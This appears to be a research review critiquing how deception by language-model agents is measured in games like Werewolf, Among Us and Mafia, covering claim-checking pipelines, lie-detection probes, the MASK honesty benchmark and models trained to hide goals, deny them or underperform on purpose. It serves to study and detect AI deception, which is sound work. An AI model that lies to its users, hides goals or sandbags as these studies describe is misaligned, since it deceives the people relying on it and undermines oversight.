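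A human or model judge can consider evidence that a fixed update rule misses. Zhang and colleagues used ratings from such judges to evaluate a model they had trained by reinforcement learning to play the good side in nine-player Werewolf. Part of the training reward depended on how well the model's stated suspects matched the true werewolves, which rewards lucky guesses and penalises reasonable suspicion of innocent players.

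The rating instructions were meant to correct for that. Raters had to judge whether the agents' beliefs were consistent with the evidence available at the time, and whether their speeches and votes matched their private reasoning. They were told not to give a high score just because the good side had won. They read complete games without knowing whether the original or the trained model had played them.

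Zhang and colleagues used only games in which no public speech came from a fallback and at least 99% of each side's structured outputs were valid. This keeps most interface faults out of the ratings, but the ratings then apply to the models only when their formatting works.

The average rating for reading other players rose from 1.35 to 2.25 out of 5, and the average for strategic correctness rose from 1.21 to 2.38, though both were still low. In 74 matched pairs of games, the trained model was rated higher for reading others in 32, lower in 8 and the same in 34.

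Hindsight may have inflated these gains. Raters saw everyone's true role, and an accusation looks better supported to someone who knows the target is a werewolf. The trained model's win rate also rose from about 10% to at least 95% during training, so raters could have favoured it without knowing which model they were reading. Hiding the roles and the result until raters had scored the beliefs would reduce this bias.

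It is also unclear who the raters were. Zhang and colleagues describe them as invited human participants, but also mention a "scalable evaluator" that overlaps with Qwen3.7-Plus, one of the models that played the werewolves. The 74 pairs account for 148 of the 178 ratings, so a model may have supplied most of them. Leaving out the games against Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed the results, so favouritism towards that opponent is an unlikely explanation. But a model that rates these games has to distinguish justified beliefs from lucky ones, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how well its ratings agreed with human ratings.

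## QUACK: checking what agents say against the game's log

In the nine-player study, software outside the model estimated the hidden roles. Software can also check what players say, if the game gives them facts to talk about. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, May 2026) presented such a game. It resembles Among Us, an online game in which a crew does jobs around a spaceship while hidden impostors kill them one by one. When the players meet to find the killer, they talk mostly about where they were and whom they saw, and the game engine records both.

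### Six players on a ten-room map

Five crew members and one impostor move around ten rooms joined by 14 corridors. Each corridor takes one to three time steps, or ticks, to cross. Each crew member has five tasks to do in particular rooms, while the impostor has only fake tasks. The impostor can kill a crew member in the same room, but must then wait five ticks before killing again.

At each decision, a player receives two images and a text summary. One image is a map that shows the player's position and tasks but no other players. The other shows the players and bodies in the current room and anyone arriving or leaving. The summary describes what the player can see and adds details such as travel times. The software also supplies a running memory of the rooms the player has visited, the players it has encountered, the movements it has seen and any earlier meetings.

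A player can start a meeting by reporting a body they find or by pressing the emergency button in one room. The survivors speak in turn for a fixed number of rounds and then vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by ejecting the impostor, finishing all its tasks or lasting until time runs out. The impostor wins when only one crew member is left.

The prompts encourage checkable statements. They advise crew members who speak early to say what route they took, whom they met and whether they saw the victim. They advise the impostor to describe a route, claim to have done tasks, and "mix real information with strategically omitted details".

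### From a speech to a verdict

GPT-5.5 converts the claims in each speech into structured records. A claim can be about where a player was, what a player was doing, or whom the speaker saw, suspects or vouches for. Fixed code then checks the records against the log, so no model decides whether a claim is true.

In one game, a GPT-5.5 crew member said, "I saw Diana alive in Security at ticks 2–3". The pipeline handles this claim as follows:

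1. GPT-5.5 records a sighting, with the speaker, Diana, the room and a short description of the time.
2. The code uses the log to rebuild the speaker's path and work out whom the speaker could see along the way.
3. It looks for Diana in Security at that time. According to the log, she was already dead, so the verdict is "false".
4. The speaker is a crew member and the claim is a sighting, so it counts as a "spatial hallucination".

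The verdict depends on matching the claim to the right time, and the extraction prompt allows vague times such as "this round". This makes the Diana example a little suspicious. For the verdict to be right, she must have died within the first three ticks, but the speaker also says that Alice saw her alive around tick 5. Alice may have been the impostor or made a similar mistake, or the code may have checked the claim against a later moment. Yuan and colleagues don't give the time of death.

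Their human validation suggests that such errors are rare. A person checked 200 sampled claims and judged both the extraction and the verdict correct for 199. In a separate check, a person listed every claim in 20 random speeches, and GPT-5.5 had found 220 of the 223.

One error in 200 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.8%, still far below the study's rates of false claims. But most claims are true, so the sample probably contained only a few dozen of the "false" verdicts that matter most. The 20 speeches also had 11 claims each, more than the six or seven that speeches in the games seem to average.

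The validation doesn't cover why a false claim was false. The extraction prompt also excludes vague statements by design, so the validation can't show what the pipeline misses by leaving them out.

### A second extractor finds more false claims

Yuan and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 extract the claims from the 30 games in which all six players were GPT-5.5. The speeches and the checking code stayed the same:

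| Measure | GPT-5.5 as extractor | Claude Opus 4.7 as extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per game | 60.4 | 71.6 |
| Crew's spatial claims that were false | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Impostor's claims that were false | 20.5% | 30.0% |
| Accusations with no observation or testimony behind them | 10.9% | 9.5% |

The accusation rates are stable, as Yuan and colleagues emphasise, but the crew's rate of false spatial claims rose by nine points, more than the difference between any two models in the study.

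This is hard to reconcile with the validation. If GPT-5.5 misses only three claims in 223, it should have missed fewer than one per game here, yet Claude found 11 more. If the number of spatial claims grew in proportion to the total, about 70% of the extra ones would have to be false to raise the rate that much. GPT-5.5 may tend to miss false claims, or Claude may turn true statements into false records, for example by attaching the wrong time to part of a route. A person could determine which by checking the claims that only Claude found.

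### Strong crews with false alibis

The 270 games used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. In 90 games, one model played all six seats. In the other 180, one model played the crew and another played the impostor. Each of the nine combinations used the same 30 random seeds.

| Model | Wins as crew | Crew's spatial claims that were false | Accusations with no observation or testimony | Wins as impostor | Impostor's claims that were false |
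|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% | 11.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 17.3% | 12.2% | 32.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 16.4% | 12.1% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| All | 75.6% | 15.1% | 11.5% | 24.4% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.5 won the most games as crew, but about one in six of its spatial claims was wrong. A false detail may do little harm if it doesn't concern the killer, and about four other players can correct it.

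### Where accusations come from

QUACK sorts accusations by their source. 45.0% came from a player with some first-hand observation, and 43.4% named someone another player had already named in that meeting. The remaining 11.5% had neither basis, and Yuan and colleagues count only these as failures.

The criteria for the first two categories are loose. A player who called the meeting counts as having first-hand evidence even if it saw nothing that implicates the player it accuses. Testimony counts as support even if the earlier speaker had no reason for naming the target. If one player voiced a baseless suspicion and four others repeated it, the first accusation would be classed as unsupported and the other four as supported.

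The third category can be too harsh. In the paper's example, a crew member admits seeing nobody but finds Bob the most suspicious "based on route and timing". If the other players' accounts put Bob near the body, this is a reasonable inference, of the kind late speakers are prompted to make. It counts as unsupported only because the speaker was the first to draw it.

Accusations of all kinds were right about 44% of the time on average, while a crew member guessing among four other survivors would be right only 25% of the time. Yuan and colleagues nonetheless describe the accusations as inaccurate. It would help to compare how often each kind of accusation names the impostor, because if the "unsupported" ones also beat 25%, many of them probably rest on real inference.

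### Misread images, lost memories and hearsay

To test whether the agents made false claims because they misread the images, Yuan and colleagues ran 30 more all-GPT-5.5 games on the same seeds with only the text summary. False spatial claims rose from 12.4% to 17.4%, which suggests that misread images were not the main cause.

This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 makes these errors without images, but weaker evidence that images reduce them. With 30 games, the margins of error are wide (the 95% interval for the original rate runs from 9.0% to 15.9%), and the text-only games lasted longer, 20.6 ticks against 18.2, so the players had more to remember. Claude and Gemini didn't take part in this test, and either could be worse than GPT-5.5 at reading images.

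Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents misremember or misreport what happened, although the software puts each player's past rooms and encounters in its prompt. A player that gets its own route wrong has therefore misread or ignored this record, unless the record was incomplete, which would be an interface fault. Comparing each false claim with the prompt the player was given would show which of these happened.

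The form in which agents keep notes can greatly affect how accurate their statements are. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) describes AmongUs-X, a text version of Among Us. When agents kept free-form notes, 64.5% of their meeting statements contained errors, such as mentioning rooms they had never visited. The rate was about the same with no notes (59.8%), but fell to 7.8% when agents used a fixed form to record rooms and sightings.

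The form isn't the only reason for the lower error rate, because AmongUs-X also has a validator that rejects impossible statements before the other players hear them. With the validator switched off, crew members' error rate was 26.3%. Still, changing the test software can shift the rate of honest errors by tens of percentage points, so QUACK's 15.1% applies to these models with this particular memory.

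A crew member can also repeat an impostor's lie. Suppose the impostor, Bob, claims to have been in Storage, and a crew member later says, "Bob was in Storage, so it can't be him." The printed extraction prompt has no field for hearsay, so QUACK could record this as a false location claim by an honest player. The crew member has trusted the wrong person, which is an inference failure, but it hasn't lost track of where it was. In AmongUs-X without the validator, 2.8% of crew statements presented hearsay as something the speaker had seen.

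### When the crew misses a lie

The crew ejected the impostor after 75.2% of the meetings in which it made a verifiably false claim. Yuan and colleagues treat the remaining quarter as a failure to use evidence that was available in principle. But that evidence is in the log, which the crew can't see. If the impostor falsely claims to have been alone in Storage and nobody else went there, no crew member can refute it. A fairer test would include only false claims that conflict with something a surviving crew member saw.

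The figure also lacks a comparison with how crews did when the impostor told no checkable lie. They may have done nearly as well, since 69.1% of ejections across all games removed the impostor.

AmongUs-X removes the problem of missing evidence by comparing location claims with the log and putting the result in the listeners' prompts, where a false claim appears as "LIE DETECTED". Listeners then need little inference to eject the speaker, and an honest player who makes a mistake can get the same label as a liar.

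Yuan and colleagues also describe the impostors' lies as crude. Only 1.3% of the impostors' deceptive claims were close to the truth rather than flatly false, a pattern they call "deception collapse". But a lie isn't necessarily better for being close to the truth, because a completely false alibi that no witness can contradict is safer than a slightly false one that many can.

An impostor who follows the prompt's advice to leave out details may not say anything false. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) analysed 1,100 text-only games of Among Us between Llama 3.2 agents. The agents deceived mostly through vague or hedged statements and rarely told outright falsehoods. QUACK's extractor would skip most such vague statements, so its results can't show whether the newer models also deceive by being vague.

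### Honest mistakes as a baseline

In another of the paper's examples, an impostor says it passed Security and that "Eve was alive there around tick 12", when Eve was dead. The crew member's claim about Diana has the same form and got the same verdict, but QUACK counts it as a hallucination and the impostor's claim as deception, only because the speakers have different roles.

The impostor may well have been lying, since claiming to have seen Eve alive helps its alibi. But the same model also makes false claims when it plays as a crew member and has little reason to lie, so some of an impostor's false claims are probably mistakes too. The model's rate of false claims as crew gives a baseline for how often it makes such mistakes.

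Other evidence supports treating crew errors as honest. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a lie-detection study, used Among Us games between seven models. Crew members lied so rarely that the researchers had to create all 1,616 examples of crew lies by instructing a model to state a particular falsehood. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which studies deception by agents that see images, can't use crew errors as a baseline because its labeling instructions reveal the players' roles and allow deception labels only for impostors.

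QUACK checks both sides' claims, but the published rates of 15.1% for the crew and 22.1% for the impostor use different formulas. The crew's rate covers only claims about locations and sightings, and counts both "false" and "wrong room" verdicts as errors. The impostor's rate covers every checkable claim, including those about tasks, and counts only "false" verdicts.

Suppose a player makes 12 spatial claims and 8 claims about activities. One spatial claim is false, another names the wrong room, and three of the activity claims are false. The crew formula gives 2/12, or 17%, and the impostor formula gives 4/20, or 20%. The player would seem less truthful as an impostor than as a crew member after making the same statements.

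The study defines one measure the same way for both roles, the share of checkable claims that are true. It was 76.8% for crews and 62.6% for impostors. That 14-point gap would be a better estimate than 22.1% of how much more often impostors make false claims, but a problem with the averages probably inflates it.

Every checkable claim is labelled true, false, wrong room or near miss. In the all-Claude games, 38.8% of the impostor's claims were true and 11.2% were false, a total of exactly 50.0%. There were no near misses, and wrong-room claims probably don't make up the other half, because Claude's true and false claims added up to 99.4% and 100% when it played the impostor against the other two crews. The likely explanation is that 15 of the 30 games had no checkable impostor claims and the software averaged them in as zeros.

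Without those games, Claude's false-claim rate would double to 22.4%, close to its 24.6% and 23.6% against the other crews. Similar calculations for the other settings suggest about 40 empty games in total and an overall false-claim rate for impostors of about 26%. Empty games may also have lowered the crews' error rates, particularly Claude's. The Claude crew's claims were 84.4% true against a GPT-5.5 impostor but 52.0% true against a Gemini impostor, although the crew's rate of false spatial claims hardly changed.

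Three settings seem to have no empty games: Gemini crews against Claude impostors, Gemini crews against GPT-5.5 impostors, and GPT-5.5 crews against Claude impostors. In these settings, an average of 82.0% of crew claims and 75.8% of impostor claims were true, a gap of only about six points.

A rough calculation shows what this implies. Let *e* be the rate at which honest claims turn out untrue, *q* the share of the impostor's claims that are untrue, and *d* the share that are deliberate falsehoods. If the impostor makes honest mistakes at the crew's rate whenever it isn't lying, then

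$$q=d+(1-d)e,\quad\text{so}\quad d=\frac{q-e}{1-e}$$

With *e* = 0.180 and *q* = 0.242, *d* is about 0.08, so about 8% of the impostor's claims would be deliberate falsehoods, and roughly two-thirds of its untrue claims would be honest mistakes.

These numbers are only illustrative, because different models played the two roles and impostors may talk more about tasks, where their error rate could be different. A matched measure would compare the same model in both roles on the same types of claim, count the same verdicts as errors, and exclude the empty games. Yuan and colleagues have released the game logs, so other researchers could calculate this measure without running new games.

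Even a matched measure would only estimate how many of the impostor's false claims were deliberate. To tell whether the impostor was lying about Eve, an evaluator would need evidence of what it believed when it spoke, such as its private answer to the same question.

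## Among Us: telling a lie from a mistake

The standard definition of a lie in philosophy is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead someone. *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers have argued that the intent to mislead isn't necessary.

Under this definition, a lie can be true. Suppose an impostor thinks it was in Electrical and says "Medbay" to hide this, but it has lost track of its location and was actually in Medbay. It has still lied, even though its statement is true. A crew member who names the wrong room by mistake has not lied.

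An impostor can also deceive without lying, by pretending to do a task or steering the discussion with true remarks. *Lies We Can See* moved the game into the 3D world of Minecraft so that agents could deceive through their movements as well as their words.

### One wrong room and its explanations

Milkowski and Weninger give the example of an agent that says "I was in Medbay the whole time" after killing someone in Electrical. They class this as falsification, which means stating something known to be false. It probably is, but there are other ways to end up naming the wrong room:

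| What may have happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The prompt gave an old or incorrect location | The exact prompt, compared with the game log |
| The agent misread the map or its current position | Wrong private answers about where it is and which rooms adjoin it |
| It forgot where it had been | A wrong private answer that becomes right when the prompt repeats its route |
| It filled a gap in its notes with a bad guess | Private reasoning that starts from correct facts and reaches the wrong room |
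| It lied | A private answer of "Electrical" just before it says "Medbay" |

A sample prompt from another text version of the game shows how easily an agent's memory of its location can go out of date. An impostor has travelled through a vent from Medbay to Electrical. The prompt gives its location as Electrical, but its memory from the previous turn still places it in Medbay. The agent recorded its route correctly anyway. If it had relied on the old memory in a meeting, it would have sincerely named Medbay, and an evaluator would probably have mistaken this for an invented alibi.

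### What the deception rating measures

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built their version of *Among Us* to study deception that the prompt doesn't directly request. Five crew members and two impostors move around 14 rooms. On each turn, an agent summarises its memory, writes a plan and chooses from a list of legal actions. Their prompt explains the rules and gives no examples of deception, but it tells impostors to craft their speech carefully.

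The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting both impostors within 50 steps. The impostors win if time runs out or if they kill enough of the crew. According to the paper, they must outnumber the remaining crew, but according to the prompt, equal numbers are enough. If the engine follows the paper, the prompt misinforms impostors about when they win.

In April 2025, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games between 18 models and gave each model a "Deception Elo", adapted from chess ratings. Every model starts at 1500. If an impostor has rating $R_i$ and the crew's average rating is $R_c$, the impostor's expected score is

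$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_c-R_i)/400}}$$

After the game, its rating changes by 32(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Against an equally rated crew, *E* is 0.5, so a win adds 16 points and a loss removes 16.

The rating calculation does not include anything the impostor says. An impostor gains the same 16 points whether it talks its way out of three meetings, kills quickly before anyone finds a body, does nothing while its partner wins the game, or wins because the crew is too slow with its tasks. An impostor that misreads the map and kills in front of a witness loses points however well it lies. The rating therefore reflects understanding of the game and luck in partners and opponents, as well as skill at lying.

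The evidence is mixed on how much discussion affects who wins. O'Gara (2023) found that more advanced models were the better killers in 18 of 24 comparisons in *Hoodwinked*, an earlier murder game, and attributed this to persuasion rather than to different actions. In Milkowski and Weninger's games between Llama 3.2 agents, the amounts of vagueness, concealment and falsehood didn't predict who won, whereas adding impostors sharply reduced the crew's chances.

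Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also rated how well models played as crew members, and called this rating "Detection Elo". Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better than the others as impostors but only about average as crew. They infer that frontier models are improving more at deception than at detection.

The team sizes could produce much of this pattern. Suppose a team's strength is the average of its members' skill, and one model is 200 points better than the rest in both roles. That model would raise a two-player impostor team by 100 points but a five-player crew by only 40. Its detection rating would look ordinary because the four other crew members dilute its contribution. Filling every crew seat with the same model would remove most of this effect.

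### What the probes learned to detect

The researchers also trained linear probes to detect lying and deception from the activations of Phi-4, a small open-weight model. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations at layer 20 of 40 for the last ten tokens of each example. One probe, trained on the RepEng dataset of contrasting honest and dishonest text from outside the game, reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception on Among Us. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

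The labels behind these figures don't separate lies from mistakes. GPT-4o-mini read each step of 400 games, including the player's role and private thoughts, and scored lying from 1 to 10. It was told that the score was "purely about factual correctness, not strategy", so a crew member who sincerely named the wrong room should get a high score for lying. The confusion begins with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's definition of lying, which requires intent, even though they give hallucination as an example of lying without deception.

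The deception label has a different problem, because it largely coincides with being an impostor. The researchers report AUROCs above 0.95 even for the deceptive statement without the reasoning that preceded it. If the instructions were still in the model's context, the probe could have detected the role they assigned. Without them, the activations couldn't contain where the speaker had really been, so the probe must have relied on the wording. Also, 77% of the actions in the full test set weren't speech, and an action such as walking to another room can't be a lie.

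Some evidence suggests that the probes detect more than falsehood. Probes trained on instructed dishonesty failed on TruthfulQA, a set of true and false answers to factual questions, where nobody had told the model to lie. But they also reacted to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion". A comparison of impostors' lies with crew members' honest errors is still missing. According to the GPT-4o-mini scores, crew members almost never lied, so these games contain few such errors, but QUACK's crews made many.

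The researchers had similar trouble with sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into features with readable descriptions. A feature described as promoting honesty separated impostors from crew members with an AUROC of 0.967. But when the researchers used such features to steer Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty, impostors either behaved as before or wrote nonsense.

### Measuring belief apart from the statement

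A benchmark from March 2025 handles the distinction better. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a task that would go better with a false claim about some fact, such as the US poverty rate.
2. In separate conversations, the evaluators ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions to check that the belief is consistent.
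3. A judge model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares them.

The statement counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model expresses consistently. Evasive replies don't count as lies, nor do statements made when the model's expressed beliefs are inconsistent. Comparing the belief with the truth gives a separate accuracy score, so a model that repeats a false belief it holds is inaccurate but honest. The procedure doesn't test for intent to mislead; instead, Ren and colleagues wrote prompts in which a false answer would plausibly mislead somebody.

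They tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of them, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). All of these models are far less capable than those of December 2026.

On 150 examples, the automatic labels agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. That is adequate for comparing models that lie in a third of cases, but it could be far too inaccurate for a game in which lies are rarer. The rough calculation from QUACK's logs suggested that 8% of an impostor's claims were deliberate falsehoods. If the labels were wrong 13.6% of the time for lies and honest claims alike, then in every 100 claims they would correctly label about 7 as lies and mislabel about 13 honest claims as lies.

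### Private questions at the right moment

In its summary of MASK, *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the benchmark also skips the belief questions when the prompt supplies the facts. *Telling FIBS* similarly accepts clear evidence in the context as proof of belief. This is reasonable after a short briefing but risky in a long game, where nearly all the relevant facts come from the prompt. QUACK's agents misreported their movements even though the software kept a record of them in the prompt, so a game evaluator has to ask agents what they believe.

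If the evaluator asks "Where were you at step 12?" before the meeting, the question may remind the agent of something it had forgotten or warn it to prepare an alibi. If the evaluator waits until after the meeting, the agent's notes may already contain the alibi. The evaluator can avoid both problems by saving the prompt the agent is about to answer and running a copy in which a private question replaces the request to speak. The copy's answer never enters the game, so it can't change how anyone plays.

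The copy might still lie, since its prompt says that it is an impostor who needs to avoid detection. *Telling FIBS* describes a neutral test that changes the context just enough to remove the incentive to lie. In Among Us, the evaluator could keep the route and observations but say that the game has ended and the answer can't affect the result. Asking several times would also help. In one experiment, *Telling FIBS* kept an exam question only if the model gave the same answer in all ten neutral runs.

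Even then, a model may answer differently once it is out of its role. *Telling FIBS* trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny this when asked. A probe flagged 94% of those denials as false. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, for whom the model had no such goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. *Telling FIBS* suggests that the model in that role might be said to believe its denial. Questioning an impostor outside its role could likewise change the belief the evaluator is trying to measure.

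A private answer also doesn't show whether the agent intended to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, habit is the better explanation.

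An evaluator can run the same test on an impostor that claims to have been in Medbay, replaying its turn with only one change: a witness has just reported seeing it in Electrical. An agent that chose its alibi to be believed should change its story or try to discredit the witness. If it repeats the alibi word for word, it may be using a stock phrase.

### What a permitted lie shows

The rules of Among Us allow impostors to lie, and the other players expect it. A model that refused to lie as an impostor would play badly, but we couldn't conclude that it was more honest with its users. Lying in the game is therefore weak evidence that a model tends to lie elsewhere.

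Smith and colleagues raise this problem even for MASK, which tries to avoid obvious fiction. One of its prompts casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a scene like one from a thriller, including a rigid posture and unflinching gaze. When asked about the benchmark's prompts, it often guessed that an AI researcher had written them. If the model thought it was writing fiction, then, like an actor on stage, it may not have intended to deceive anybody.

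Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, however, argue that the game is a useful proxy for situations where deception would help an agent achieve its goals. A model's ability to deceive matters for safety whatever its current disposition, because further training or a different prompt might change that disposition. Smith and colleagues argue that evaluating a deception detector requires examples confidently labelled as deceptive or honest. Researchers lack such examples, and a game at least helps provide them, because it records the facts and gives one side a motive to lie.

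The same model can rank very differently on the two kinds of test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the strongest impostors in the sandbox, but it had the lowest lying rate of the ten models in MASK's main table. One model can't establish a general pattern, but this result is a good reason not to treat an impostor's win rate as a measure of dishonesty.

### From one kind of lie to another

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested whether a detector works on new kinds of lies, using 13 models that they had trained to hide something. Some, for example, acted on a belief that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. To check that the belief was real, the researchers looked for it in the models' reasoning and gave some of the models new tasks that depended on it, such as translating a sentence into a language with gendered grammar.

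Detectors that worked well on instructed lies did much worse here. Median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for an existing type of probe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a new one. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, but this test favoured it because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

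*Telling FIBS* reported better results in October 2026, using probes trained on 163,016 transcripts, some of them from Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's game. The probes were tested on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of them, but only 63% for a model trained to underperform at maths. The researchers argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when it denies having it.

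The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks examples, while balanced accuracy also depends on the cut-off for calling something a lie. The existing probe in Cooney and colleagues' study had an AUROC of 0.75 even though its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Games also supplied less than a fifth of the *Telling FIBS* training data, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the improvement.

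### Comparing models with people

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, asked whether models deceive better than people. They ran 35 games of Mafia, each with eight ordinary players and two mafia members, all GPT-4o agents, and compared them with 28 games between people. They then had GPT-4-Turbo guess the two mafia members from transcripts with the roles removed.

| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
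|---|---|---|
| At least one mafia member identified | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Both identified | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Same, by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The data don't support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that the models deceive better than people. The human games had slightly fewer players on average, which accounts for 2.5 of the 6.3 points in the first comparison. The percentages also combine transcripts of the same games cut off after different days. Even if all 198 transcripts were independent, a gap of this size would often arise by chance (*p* is about 0.37).

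The transcripts also differ in ways unrelated to deception. A GPT-4o game contained roughly 29,500 words, compared with 430 in a human game. Kao and colleagues argue that length can't have overwhelmed the detector, because it did better when it read more days of play. But later days also add new votes and deaths, and that information could outweigh the harm from extra text. The mafia may have been hard to spot because ten copies of one model sound alike, or because confused villagers looked as suspicious as the mafia did.

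The study counts everything a mafia member says as a lie, including true statements. In a fairer comparison, people and models would defend the same player in the same position, at the same length, and researchers would measure how often the same listeners believed them.

### Two ways to misjudge a model

If an evaluator labels every false statement as a lie, a model that often loses track of rooms will look dishonest, and training it against those labels might not make it more honest. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that penalising outright falsehoods can encourage vagueness. An agent penalised this way could learn to avoid naming rooms, for example. Vague statements made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements in their games.

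A capable deceiver can also pass a test because it misunderstood the game. Kao and colleagues first used similar wording for the daytime vote and the mafia's choice of a victim at night. One mafia agent, Finley, mistook night for day and chose a player it claimed to find suspicious, although it already knew who the mafia were. The researchers noticed the mistake because they had asked for Finley's reasoning, and they changed the wording to "lynch" by day and "kill" by night.

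An evaluator who saw only Finley's choices might have concluded that the model was too weak a player to deceive anyone. Before concluding this, the evaluator should check privately that the agent knows which phase it is in, who its partner is and how its side wins. If the agent knows all this and still can't maintain an alibi, the poor result is much better evidence that it lacks the skill.
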